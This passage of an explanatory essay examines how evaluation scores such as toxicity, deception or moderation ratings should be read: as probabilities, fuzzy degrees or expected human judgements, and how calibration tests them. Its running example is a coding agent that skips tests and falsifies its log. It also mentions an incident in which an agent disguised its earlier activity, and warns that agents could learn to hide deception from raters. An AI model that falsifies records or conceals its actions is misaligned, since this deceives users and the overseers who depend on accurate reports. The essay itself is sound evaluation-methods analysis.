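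Scores for two populations can differ even when their members judge alike. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their English translations for toxicity. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a site that removed everything above 0.7 would have removed ten times as many in German as in English.

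Nogara and colleagues didn't ask German speakers to rate the tweets, but their evidence suggests that a fault in the program raised the German scores, rather than German readers being less tolerant of rudeness or the translation software softening the language. Italian tweets scored about the same as their English translations, and when the researchers translated Italian tweets into German and English, the German versions again scored higher. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones. A few exact values made up more than 10% of all the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, a pattern that readers' attitudes would not produce.

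### Membership as a prediction about labels

In the likelihood view of fuzzy sets, John is tall to degree 0.7 if 70% of respondents call him tall. Ellen Hisdal, in *Are Grades of Membership Probabilities?* (1988), used a similar idea to explain why a single person gives grades between 0 and 1. She proposed that someone who grades John 0.7 is estimating the probability that a man of his height would be called tall in everyday conditions, where people judge height without measuring it.

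For example, Mary calls a man tall if she thinks he is at least 180 cm. She judges height by eye and makes errors, so she would call a 182.6 cm man "tall" about 70% of the time. When someone tells her that John is exactly 182.6 cm and asks for a grade, she can answer 0.7 even though her own boundary is sharp.

People also hesitate over borderline cases whose exact height they can see, so mistakes about height can't be the whole explanation. If Mary knows that other people draw the line elsewhere, her 0.7 may be a forecast of their answers as well as her own.

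In *How Tall Is Tall?*, Schmidt, Goodman and colleagues (2009) tested whether simple rules could predict such answers. They showed each of 181 adults one set of rectangular shapes of various heights, gave the shapes an invented name such as "pimwits", and asked which were the tall pimwits. They then compared the share of people who chose each shape with the predictions of nine models. The table shows six of the models, each with its best overall settings.

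| Rule for which shapes are tall | Average error in the predicted share |
|---|---|
| Far enough above the average, in standard deviations | 0.094 |
| In the top part of the range from shortest to tallest | 0.098 |
| In the tallest of several clusters | 0.098 |
| Among the tallest fixed percentage | 0.124 |
| Above the biggest gap in heights | 0.251 |
| Above one fixed height, whatever the set | 0.283 |

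The fixed-height rule did worst, as expected if people compare each shape with the rest of its set. The percentage rule predicted too many tall shapes for some sets and too few for others, so no single percentage would work.

A second experiment, with 107 adults, used sets in which the best three rules made different predictions. The rule based on standard deviations needed a much higher cut-off than in the first experiment to match people's choices. The range rule worked with almost the same setting in both experiments, counting a shape as tall if it was in roughly the top 29% of the range. In a set whose heights run from 100 to 200 cm, the boundary would be about 171 cm.

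The range rule and most of the others add random variation to the boundary so that they can predict shares between 0 and 1. Schmidt and colleagues note that this variation may lie between people or within one person. Each adult judged only one set, so the results fit both a population in which each person has a different sharp boundary and one in which everyone is unsure of the boundary. An evaluator who only wants to predict the share doesn't need to know which is true.

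### Why raters disagree

When raters disagree about an item, evaluators often keep only the most common answer, called the majority label. A soft label records the share of raters who gave each answer. A comment that three of five raters call toxic gets the same majority label as one that all five call toxic, but their soft labels are 0.6 and 1. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, all five raters gave the same rating for only 15% of comments.

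The choice of label affects what a classifier's output means. If 60% of people would call a certain kind of comment toxic, a classifier trained on soft labels should give it 0.6, which is the expected judgement. A classifier trained on the majority labels of panels should instead give the probability that most of a panel would say "toxic", which is 0.68 for panels of five people and about 0.98 for panels of 101.

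Some benchmarks have a single official answer for each question instead of votes. Ying and colleagues found that their participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. For the benchmark on supportive language, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The official answer for the remark about her art was "unsupportive".

Raters can disagree for three reasons. One is error, for example when someone gets tired or misreads a comment. Asking the same people again helps show how common errors are. Adding more raters does not remove the effect of errors on a soft label. If 10% of answers are errors, a comment that everyone considers toxic will have a soft label of about 0.9 however many people answer. A majority label would correct these errors, but it would also hide any real disagreement.

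Raters also disagree when the question is unclear. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators were all university-educated Europeans between 18 and 30 with weeks of practice, yet one labelled more than eight times as many tweets toxic as another did. The researchers attribute this partly to the instructions, which gave annotators only Jigsaw's one-sentence definition. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its own raters could apply the label for either reason alone. Clearer instructions would reduce this kind of disagreement.

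People can also disagree because they have different standards, even if they read carefully and understand the question in the same way. More raters would measure this disagreement more precisely but would not remove it. An evaluator who wants to know how a population would judge a comment should keep this disagreement in the score, because it is part of what she is trying to predict.

### AI judges and expected ratings

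Evaluators who use a language model as a judge usually check it by comparing its ratings with people's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where an item has more than one reasonable rating.

Suppose ten raters must call a transcript either "deceptive" or "not deceptive", and five choose each answer. If all ten thought both answers were reasonable and picked one arbitrarily, they would all accept either answer from an AI judge. But if each half thought the other half was wrong, half the raters would reject whichever answer the judge gave. The evaluator could distinguish these cases by letting raters tick every answer they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues report that the judge chosen by commonly used methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for several correct ratings.

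A judge can also agree with most majority labels and still be bad at predicting what share of people chose each label. The language models tested in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (Ni et al., 2025) had trouble predicting how much people would disagree. Training models to reason through problems with checkable answers, which usually improves their performance, made these predictions worse. The study is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

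Some evaluators use the judge's own uncertainty to calculate an expected rating. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, before it writes one. If the instructions ask for a mark from 1 to 5, the calculation has three steps:

1. Read off the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" at the point where the judge is about to write its mark.
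2. Divide each by their total, so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply each mark by its probability and add the results.

The table gives the probabilities for two judges after the second step.

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 3.8 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 3.8 |

For judge A, the sum is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.45 + 1.60 + 1.50 = 3.8. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts this to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by 5 instead would give 0.76, and no transcript could score 0.

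The expected rating can distinguish between two transcripts that would both get a 4 if the judge wrote only its most likely mark. But like any average, it hides the difference between judge A, which usually gives a middling or high mark, and judge B, which gives either the highest mark or the lowest. Calculating it also means treating the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

Some developers don't let users see token probabilities. GPT-4's were hidden when Liu, Iter and colleagues built *G-Eval* (2023), an early system that used expected ratings. They instead asked the model for its mark 20 times and used the share of times it gave each mark as that mark's probability. Repeating the question also helps when a judge writes out its reasoning before its mark. The reasoning may make one mark almost certain, and only a fresh attempt would show that the judge could have reached a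 different conclusion.

In all these methods, a 0.40 for the mark 4 is the probability that this judge will write "4". The share of people who would give a 4 may differ. To use the expected rating as an estimate of people's judgement, an evaluator has to compare it with ratings from the population she wants to predict.

### When most people are wrong

Suppose the coding agent skips half the tests and edits the log to show a complete run. Of 100 people who read the transcript and the log, only five notice that the times are inconsistent and call the agent's behaviour deceptive. The expected judgement is 0.05, which is a correct prediction of how readers would judge it. But the behaviour is clearly deceptive, and an investigator who has recovered the original log would give it a class probability close to 1.

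This score falls as the agent gets better at hiding what it did. The agent in the AISI incident also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. If developers trained agents to get low scores from readers, the agents might learn to hide deception instead of learning to stop deceiving.

Majorities can also be wrong about toxicity, depending on how the evaluator defines it. If "toxic" means that most readers find a comment toxic, the majority is right by definition. But Jigsaw's definition also refers to whether people are likely to leave the discussion, which depends on how people actually behave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them, so raters could all expect a comment to drive people away and be mistaken.

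Supporters of the expected-judgement reading can reply that only informed judges should count. If the judges are experienced programmers who have seen the original log and the agent's working notes, perhaps 95 out of 100 would call the transcript deceptive, which would make the score 0.95.

This works only if "informed" has a definition that doesn't depend on the answer. If the evaluator counts people as informed only when they recognise the deception, she has to know whether the transcript is deceptive before she can choose the judges, so their votes add no information. She could instead specify what the judges see and how long they have, for example one hour with the full log and the working notes. These judges can still miss a deception that left no trace in that material.

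Judges who know all the facts may still disagree about whether the word "deceptive" applies. If 70% of them say a careless summary was deceptive, then under the likelihood view 0.7 is the degree to which it was deceptive.

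## How to tell which reading a score supports

Scores often reach readers without their definitions. A developer might receive the coding agent's transcript marked "deceptive: 0.7" and be unable to reach the evaluator who wrote the number. Four questions help the developer work out what the score can mean.

| Question | Class probability | Degree | Shared properties | Expected judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
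| Would full knowledge of the facts push the number to 0 or 1? | Yes | No | No, it gives the exact count | Only if readers who knew the facts would all agree |
| Must the scores of rival classes add up to 1? | Yes | No | No | Yes, if each reader picks one class |
| What would show the number to be wrong? | Many more or fewer than 70% of transcripts with this score prove deceptive | Informed speakers rank the transcript differently | A recount of the marks | A poll of the chosen population |
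| What action does it justify? | Investigating, or acting on the odds | A response that fits what the agent did | Looking at which marks are present | Preparing for how readers will react |

### Full knowledge

Suppose investigators recover the complete log, the working notes and all other evidence of why the agent wrote that all the tests passed. If "deceptive" means intending to mislead the user, they now know whether the transcript is deceptive, so a class probability of 0.7 becomes 0 or 1. A score of 0.7 for the degree of deception stays at 0.7 if the evaluator already had the facts right.

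*Fuzzy Time in LTL* (2012) contrasts two forecasts about electricity. A 3.8% probability of a power outage tomorrow becomes 0 or 1 when tomorrow comes. "The number of outages tomorrow will be low" can stay unsettled even after someone has counted the outages, because nobody has defined "low". A definition such as "fewer than three" would make it an ordinary forecast.

This is Laskey's clarity test applied to a score instead of a question. Like that test, it can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty if epistemicists are right that "deceptive" has a hidden boundary.

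### Rival classes

The evaluator may also have scored the transcript as "careless" and "accurate". If the three classes exclude one another and cover every case, their probabilities must add up to 1, as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 do. Degrees of membership could also be 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, because a summary can be both fairly deceptive and fairly careless. *A note on the potentials of probabilistic and fuzzy logic* (2022) gives the general rule that a thing's degrees of membership in several fuzzy sets can add up to less than, exactly or more than 1.

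Dominitz and Manski (2026) point out in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* that nobody can change one probability without changing others. If the evaluator raises the probability of "deceptive" from 0.7 to 0.9, the total for the other two classes must fall from 0.3 to 0.1, but she can raise the degree of membership in one class without changing the rest.

Adding up the scores is more useful for ruling out the probability reading than for confirming it. If the scores for three mutually exclusive classes total 1.4, they can't be a consistent set of probabilities. But a total of 1 is only weak evidence that they are probabilities, since classifier programs usually force their outputs to add up to 1, whatever the raw values measured. With only two classes, "deceptive" and "not deceptive", the total can't distinguish probabilities from degrees of membership, because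 Zadeh's rule sets the degree of "not deceptive" to 1 minus the degree of "deceptive".

### Errors and actions

If a score of 0.7 is a class probability, one honest transcript doesn't show that it was wrong, because three in ten transcripts with that score should be honest. To check the score, the developer would need a series of transcripts with known answers. An expected judgement is easier to check. If 70% of the population would call the transcript deceptive, about 95% of random samples of 100 people should contain between 61 and 79 who call it deceptive.

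A degree is wrong if it rests on a mistake about the facts, for example if the evaluator thought the agent ran half of the tests when it ran nine-tenths. It is also wrong if competent speakers who know all the facts consistently find a transcript scored 0.7 less deceptive than one scored 0.5. Speakers can test the order of the scores this way, but not whether 0.7 should have been 0.72. If the evaluator can't name any observation that would count against her score, the developer has no reason to rely on it.

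The possible actions differ too. If leaving a deceptive agent running costs the developer £4,000 on average and suspending an honest one costs £1,000, the better action depends on the class probability that the agent is deceptive. At 0.7, leaving the agent running has an expected cost of 0.7 × £4,000 = £2,800, and suspending it has an expected cost of 0.3 × £1,000 = £300. The developer should suspend the agent at this or any other probability above 0.2.

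A degree of 0.7 can't be used in this calculation, because it doesn't imply a 30% chance that the agent is honest. The developer knows what the agent did and has to decide how to respond, for example by requiring the full log with every report. If the score is the share of listed properties that the transcript has, the developer needs to know which properties those are. If it is an expected judgement, the developer can expect most users who read the transcript to feel deceived, whether or not they are right.

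### Bezdek's two bottles

James Bezdek's editorial *Fuzzy Models* (1993) shows how a degree and a probability can lead to different choices. A traveller who has gone a week in the desert without a drink finds two bottles and must choose one to drink from. The label on bottle A gives 0.91 as the degree to which its liquid belongs to the set of drinkable liquids. The label on bottle B gives 0.91 as the probability that its liquid is drinkable.

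She should choose A, because a degree of 0.91 means the liquid is fairly similar to perfectly drinkable ones such as pure water. It might be swamp water, but it shouldn't be acid. There is about a one in ten chance that bottle B contains something undrinkable, which could be deadly.

Bezdek then lets the traveller see what the bottles contain. A holds beer, and its degree is still 0.91. B holds hydrochloric acid, so its probability drops from 0.91 to 0.

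The choice also depends on the number. If both labels read 0.5, Bezdek expects many people to switch to B, because B would have an even chance of being drinkable, while A, drinkable only to degree 0.5, would presumably be unfit to drink.

The choice between A and B also depends on facts the labels don't give. A is the better choice only if the person who assigned the degrees gave no poison a degree as high as 0.91, and Bezdek explicitly sets aside the possibility of someone devious enough to do that. The case against B depends on how bad an undrinkable liquid would be. Suppose clean water is worth 100 to the traveller, the liquid in A 80, and poison −10,000. If B holds either clean water or poison, it is worth 0.91 × 100 − 0.09 × 10,000 = −809 on average, compared with 80 for A. If the undrinkable liquid were instead harmless and worth 0, B would be worth 91 on average, and she should drink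 from it.

A company may have to choose between an AI model that is reliable to degree 0.91 and one that has a 0.91 probability of being reliable. It needs to know what faults the first model has and what the second would do if it turned out to be unreliable.

### Expected degree

If bottle B holds either clean water, drinkable to degree 1, or acid, drinkable to degree 0, the two bottles have the same expected degree of 0.91. An expected degree combines uncertainty about the facts with the vagueness of a word:

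expected degree = p(h₁)m(h₁) + p(h₂)m(h₂) + … + p(hₙ)m(hₙ) = Σ p(h) × m(h)

Each h is one way the facts might be, and exactly one h must be true. p(h) is the probability of h, and m(h) is the degree to which the word would apply if h were true. Zadeh called this sum the probability of a fuzzy event. *The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) identifies it with the "logical probability" of a predicate such as "is tall".

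Two men can have the same expected degree of tallness for different reasons. The evaluator knows John's exact height, which makes him tall to degree 0.7, so his expected degree is 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. She hasn't seen Peter, who has a 70% chance of being clearly tall and a 30% chance of being clearly not tall, so his expected degree is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Measuring both men would leave John's score at 0.7 but change Peter's to 1 or 0.

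Most real scores are likely to mix the two. The evaluator of the coding agent might have had three explanations in mind:

| Explanation | Probability | Degree of deceptiveness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knew it had skipped half the tests and hid it | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The agent wrote a careless summary without checking | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| A faulty tool told the agent that every test had run | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
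| Expected degree | | | 0.70 |

Learning which explanation is true would change this 0.7 to 1, 0.4 or 0. If a full investigation could move a score to a different value that is still between 0 and 1, the score is probably an expected degree. The same formula gives an expected judgement if m(h) is the share of informed readers who would call the transcript deceptive when they know that h is true.

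An expected degree is enough for a decision only if the value of each outcome rises or falls in proportion to its degree. The two bottles don't meet this condition because acid is worse than swamp water by much more than the difference in their degrees. An evaluator who publishes the whole table lets readers weigh the outcomes by their own values, which they can't do with the 0.70 alone.

### Do degrees reduce to probabilities?

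The formula treats p and m as separate quantities, but some defenders of probability think m is also a probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1987) that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty and can do anything fuzzy logic can do, but better. He had already used a scoring-rule argument, similar to Joyce's later one, in *Scoring Rules and the Inevitability of Probability* (1982) to conclude that any sensible numbers for uncertainty must be probabilities or convert into them.

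Lindley's argument applies only to claims that turn out to be true or false. "Peter is over 180 cm" is such a claim, but "John is tall" may not be if John is a borderline case, and then there is no outcome to score John's 0.7 against. The argument therefore covers p(h) but needs a further step to cover m(h).

Peter Cheeseman proposed that the degree to which someone is young is a conditional probability given their age. To the earlier objection that a fixed age leaves nothing uncertain, a defender can answer that we may still not know whether a speaker would call someone of that age "young". Lassiter's account of threshold uncertainty is similar. This reduces degree to probability, but it replaces a claim about John with a claim about how people talk. An evaluator who accepts it should say which speakers she has in mind, because her score is now close to an expected judgement.

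Zadeh answered that the two theories complement each other rather than compete, according to *The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning*. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) takes the same view. The expected-degree formula supports this view to some extent, since it uses both numbers for different purposes.

*Fuzzy Logic and Probability* (2013) denies that fuzzy logic is a "poor man's probability theory", because evaluators can combine degrees of truth without knowing how the claims are related, which they can't do with probabilities. But the paper concedes that degrees of truth don't have to work this way, and Edgington's verities don't. The mathematics alone therefore can't show whether a score of 0.7 is a degree of truth or a probability.

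Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who helped develop the theory of fuzzy sets, object that the dispute mixes several uses of the same numbers. *Making sense of fuzzy sets* (Dubois and Prade, 2011) distinguishes fuzzy sets that describe things ("ontic") from those that describe ignorance ("epistemic").

The set of deceptive lines in the transcript is an ontic fuzzy set. Each line belongs to it to some degree, and the set describes the transcript itself. If someone reports only that the agent skipped "many" of 200 tests, the evaluator might decide that 100 skipped tests is possible to degree 1, 60 to degree 0.7 and 10 to degree 0. These degrees form an epistemic fuzzy set, because exactly one number is correct and the degrees describe how compatible each number is with the report. They don't have to add up to 1 either, so the lack of that requirement doesn't prove that a score describes a vague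 property.

A third use of fuzzy sets is to express preference. *New Trends and Open Problems in Fuzzy Logic and Approximate Reasoning* (Dubois and Prade, 1996) lists this use alongside similarity and uncertainty, and *The legacy of 50 years of fuzzy sets* makes much the same division. A client who calls a ten-minute delay acceptable to degree 0.7 is stating what she wants, not describing the delay or predicting it.

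Lindley's argument is strongest against the epistemic use, because the number of skipped tests has a true value, so someone could score the evaluator's numbers against it. The argument is weakest against the ontic use, where the evaluator knows every fact about the transcript and still reports 0.7. Calling that number a probability doesn't help unless she can say what it is a probability of.

### What the difference does to a choice

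Dominitz and Manski's degrees are epistemic. In standard decision theory, a person lists the possible states of the world, and each state is either on the list or not. Dominitz and Manski find this too rigid and let each state belong to the list to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, a planner choosing a climate policy could give each existing climate model a degree without assuming that one of them is correct.

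They then ask how the degrees would affect decisions. In one of their examples, a doctor chooses between monitoring a patient and treating the patient aggressively. Monitoring is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient is ill, so its expected value is 1 minus the probability of illness. Treatment has the same value either way. The figures below are invented to fit this example, with treatment worth 0.7. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best option in that row.

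| Possible probability of illness | Degree | Regret from monitoring | Regret from treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

One method multiplies an option's value in each row by the row's degree and adds the results. Monitoring gets 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 2.02, and treatment gets 2.8 × 0.7 = 1.96, so the doctor monitors the patient. Dividing the degrees by their total of 2.8 would make them add up to 1 without changing the choice. A doctor who uses this method therefore acts as if the degrees were probabilities.

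Another method, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. When each regret is multiplied by its row's degree, the largest is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for monitoring and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for treatment, so the doctor treats the patient. If the bottom row's degree were 0.5, monitoring's largest regret would fall to 0.15 and the doctor would monitor instead. Under ordinary minimax regret, which counts all three rows as fully possible, the doctor would choose treatment in both cases.

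The methods give different answers because the weighted sum uses every row, while minimax regret uses only the row where each option's regret is largest. They also differ in how they use new data. Dominitz and Manski suggest that someone who uses the weighted sum can update the degrees with Bayes' rule. Someone who uses minimax regret to choose a procedure before seeing any data would leave them unchanged.

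The paper also describes how a committed probabilist could avoid degrees by treating each one as the probability that a state is possible. Dominitz and Manski don't use this approach, because they want a theory for people who feel unable to form credible probabilities. They haven't yet tested whether such people find it easier to give degrees.

### OpenAI's moderation scores

OpenAI offers a moderation service that scores text and images from 0 to 1 in 13 categories, such as harassment and violence. The company's guide describes each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in that category. In one example, a frame from a war film gets more than 0.8 for violence.

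"Confidence" suggests a class probability, but it isn't obvious what the model is uncertain about. The model has the whole frame, and there is no hidden fact comparable to the coding agent's purpose. The remaining uncertainty is whether the frame fits OpenAI's definition of violence, or how a person applying that definition would label it. A score of 0.8 could therefore be close to an expected judgement, as Jigsaw intended the Perspective score to be, though the guide doesn't say whose judgement that would be.

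Adding up the scores can't show which reading is right, because one message can be both hateful and violent. Comparing the scores for "harassment" and "harassment/threatening" can't show it either. OpenAI defines the second category as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so its score should never be higher than the first's, whether the scores are probabilities or degrees under Zadeh's rules. If it were higher, the two scores would be inconsistent under both readings.

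The undated forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes OpenAI's earlier documentation as describing "raw scores" that "should not be interpreted as probabilities". A score of 0.8 should therefore not have been read as meaning that 80% of such inputs broke the rules. The current description omits the warning, but it doesn't say that the scores can be read that way either. It advises that policies based on the scores may need recalibration as OpenAI upgrades the model, so a cut-off of 0.8 may not flag the same content after an upgrade.

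The guide recommends treating the scores as signals, for example to send content to human reviewers rather than block it automatically. A harmless refusal can trigger a flag just because it discusses harmful content. The scores also don't measure severity, so mild teasing that is certainly harassment could score higher than a vicious message in ambiguous slang. Until developers have compared the scores with labels for their own content, the safest use is to rank items within one category.

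### Gemini's probability and severity scores

Google's safety filters for its Gemini models still separate the probability of harm from its severity. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, which covers the recent Gemini 4 Argon, defines probability as the model's confidence that content falls within a harm category, and severity as the amount of potential harm if the content is harmful. Friendly insults can have a high probability and a low severity, while a historical discussion that mentions violence can have a low probability and a high severity.

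Google's cloud platform gives developers both a probability and a severity score, each as a number and as one of four levels from "negligible" to "high". The Gemini Developer API, a separate service, gives them only probability and blocks content on that basis. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the risk of relying on probability alone with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, although many people would consider the second more severe.

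Google's *Safety and content filters* lists the scores for two blocked responses. It gives no text for one of them. The other came from a prompt that told the model to be as mean as possible and asked for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The table's last column, which is not from Google, multiplies the two scores. The product is the expected severity if harmless content counts as 0.

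| Response and category | Probability | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified text: dangerous content | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Unspecified text: hate speech | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Unspecified text: harassment | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Unspecified text: sexually explicit | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Insults to the universe: harassment | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The four probabilities for the unspecified text can add up to 1.40 because one text can belong to several categories. The severity scores behave like measures of degree, since the filter has the complete text and no further fact about the wording would move the severity from 0.43 to 0 or 1. The probabilities raise the same doubt as OpenAI's confidence scores, because the text is fully known and only its classification is in question.

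On the cloud platform, the filters are off by default for recent models. When a developer turns them on, the default method uses both scores and, according to Google, blocks content when either one reaches the chosen level. This can give a different result from multiplying the two scores. Suppose a text has a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 0.9, and the filter counts that severity as "high". The product is 0.045, but a filter set to block "high" scores would block the text. The same filter would allow the insults to the universe, whose product is 0.22, because Google rates both of their scores "medium".

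Google's rule makes sense if harm rises much faster than the severity score. If content with a severity of 0.9 does a hundred times as much damage as content with a severity of 0.3, a 5% chance of the more severe content is worse than a 72% chance of the less severe content.

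## What calibration shows and what it cannot show

Calibration, the agreement between scores and frequencies, has an exact definition. Let S be an item's score and Y its label, which is 1 if the item is positive and 0 if it is not. The scores are calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s

In words, among the items with a score of s, the share of positives is s. Many studies apply this definition to a language model's confidence in its own answers, with Y equal to 1 if the answer is correct.

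Calibration is a property of groups of items, so it doesn't show which of the transcripts scored 0.7 are deceptive. Measuring it also requires a label for every item.

### Measuring calibration by hand

Suppose an evaluator scores ten transcripts, and investigators then establish which of them were deceptive.

| Score | Transcripts | Deceptive | Share deceptive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
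| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Items are sorted into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its share of positives, weighted by the number of items in each bin. Here the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and label, so lower is better. In the top row, three deceptive transcripts add 0.04 each and two honest ones add 0.64 each, for a total of 1.40. In the bottom row, one deceptive transcript adds 0.64 and four honest ones add 0.04 each, for a total of 0.80. The Brier score across all ten transcripts is 2.20/10 = 0.22.

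In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base-rate term

- The calibration term is the average squared gap: 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02.
- Resolution measures how far the share of positives in each group lies from the overall share, called the base rate, which is 0.4 here. It is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04.
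- The base-rate term depends only on the labels: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The sum is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, as before. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that the base-rate term equals the Brier score obtained by giving every item the base rate, so useful scores must achieve a lower one.

The next table shows what would have happened if the evaluator had given the same two groups other scores. The last column is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half.

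| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

An evaluator who gives every transcript 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but her scores are useless for telling deceptive transcripts from honest ones. She has a better ECE than the evaluator who gave 0.8 and 0.2, but a worse Brier score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the same problem in a language model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

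Resolution is also limited, because it ignores direction. The scores in the bottom row are the wrong way round but have the same resolution as those in the top row. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case, a classifier that gets every label backwards and still has the highest possible resolution.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose half the transcripts in a bin have a score of 0.65 and half have a score of 0.75. If 75% of the first half and 65% of the second half are deceptive, the bin's average score and its fraction of deceptive transcripts are both 0.7. The bin then adds nothing to ECE, although every score in it is off by 0.1.

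Ten transcripts are too few to show that the evaluator is badly calibrated. Even if her score of 0.8 were exactly right for the five transcripts she gave it to, three or fewer of them would be deceptive about 26% of the time.

### One hundred transcripts, three labels

In the ten-transcript example, investigators supplied the labels. Suppose instead that ten raters read each of 100 transcripts, seven of the ten call each one deceptive, and the evaluator scores every transcript 0.7. Whether she is well calibrated depends on what she counts as the right answer. For the bottom row of the table, suppose investigators later find that 40 of the agents intended to mislead.

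| Label | Share positive | Scores are | Calibration term | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer of a randomly chosen rater | 0.7 | Exactly right | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Majority label | 1 | 0.30 too low | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Investigators' finding | 0.4 | 0.30 too high | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Every row uses the same transcripts and scores. The evaluator is perfectly calibrated when the label is a randomly chosen rater's answer, but badly underconfident when it is the majority label, which is positive for all 100 transcripts. She also cannot choose the label by looking for the lowest Brier score. The majority label gives the lowest one only because it is the same for every transcript, so there is no variation to predict.

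Each label tests a different reading of the 0.7. The evaluator can test it as an expected judgement against a randomly chosen rater's answer, as a class probability against the investigators' finding, or as the probability that most of a panel would say "deceptive" against the majority label. She therefore has to choose a reading before she can test calibration, and the result won't show whether she chose the right one. Good calibration against raters' answers shows that the scores would work as forecasts of those answers, even if their author meant something else by them.

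The calibration test fits the other two readings badly. If a score is the share of listed properties that a transcript has, an evaluator can check it just by recounting them. If a score is a degree, and every transcript is deceptive to degree 0.7, there is no yes-or-no outcome to count. An evaluator could create one by calling anything above 0.5 "deceptive", but then all 100 transcripts would be positive. The scores would again look 0.30 too low, even if every degree were correct.

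Calibration is a weak test even of an expected judgement. Suppose all ten raters call 70 of the transcripts deceptive and none calls the other 30 deceptive. Scoring every transcript 0.7 is still perfectly calibrated against a randomly chosen rater, but every score is now wrong as an expected judgement, because the share of raters who call a given transcript deceptive is either 1 or 0.

### What to calibrate against when people disagree

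In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem with real ratings from ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. ChaosNLI's creators had picked pairs that earlier raters disagreed about.

Baan and colleagues built an "oracle", a classifier that is given the votes and outputs each answer's share of them. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is 75%. They compared it with RoBERTa, a language model they had trained for the task. They also tested RoBERTa after temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a classifier's raw values by a single constant before turning them into probabilities.

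| Classifier | ECE against the majority label | Average distance from the human shares |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.25 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three, although it is the only one that reproduces people's answers exactly. Temperature scaling nearly eliminates RoBERTa's ECE but barely brings its predictions closer to the shares of people who gave each answer.

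Baan and colleagues recommend the distance in the last column. For each item, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the classifier's probability for each answer and the share of raters who gave it. It distinguishes the two versions of the 100 transcripts, averaging 0 if seven of ten raters call each transcript deceptive and 0.42 if the raters are unanimous about every transcript. However, it needs many raters per item, and most data sets have only a few.

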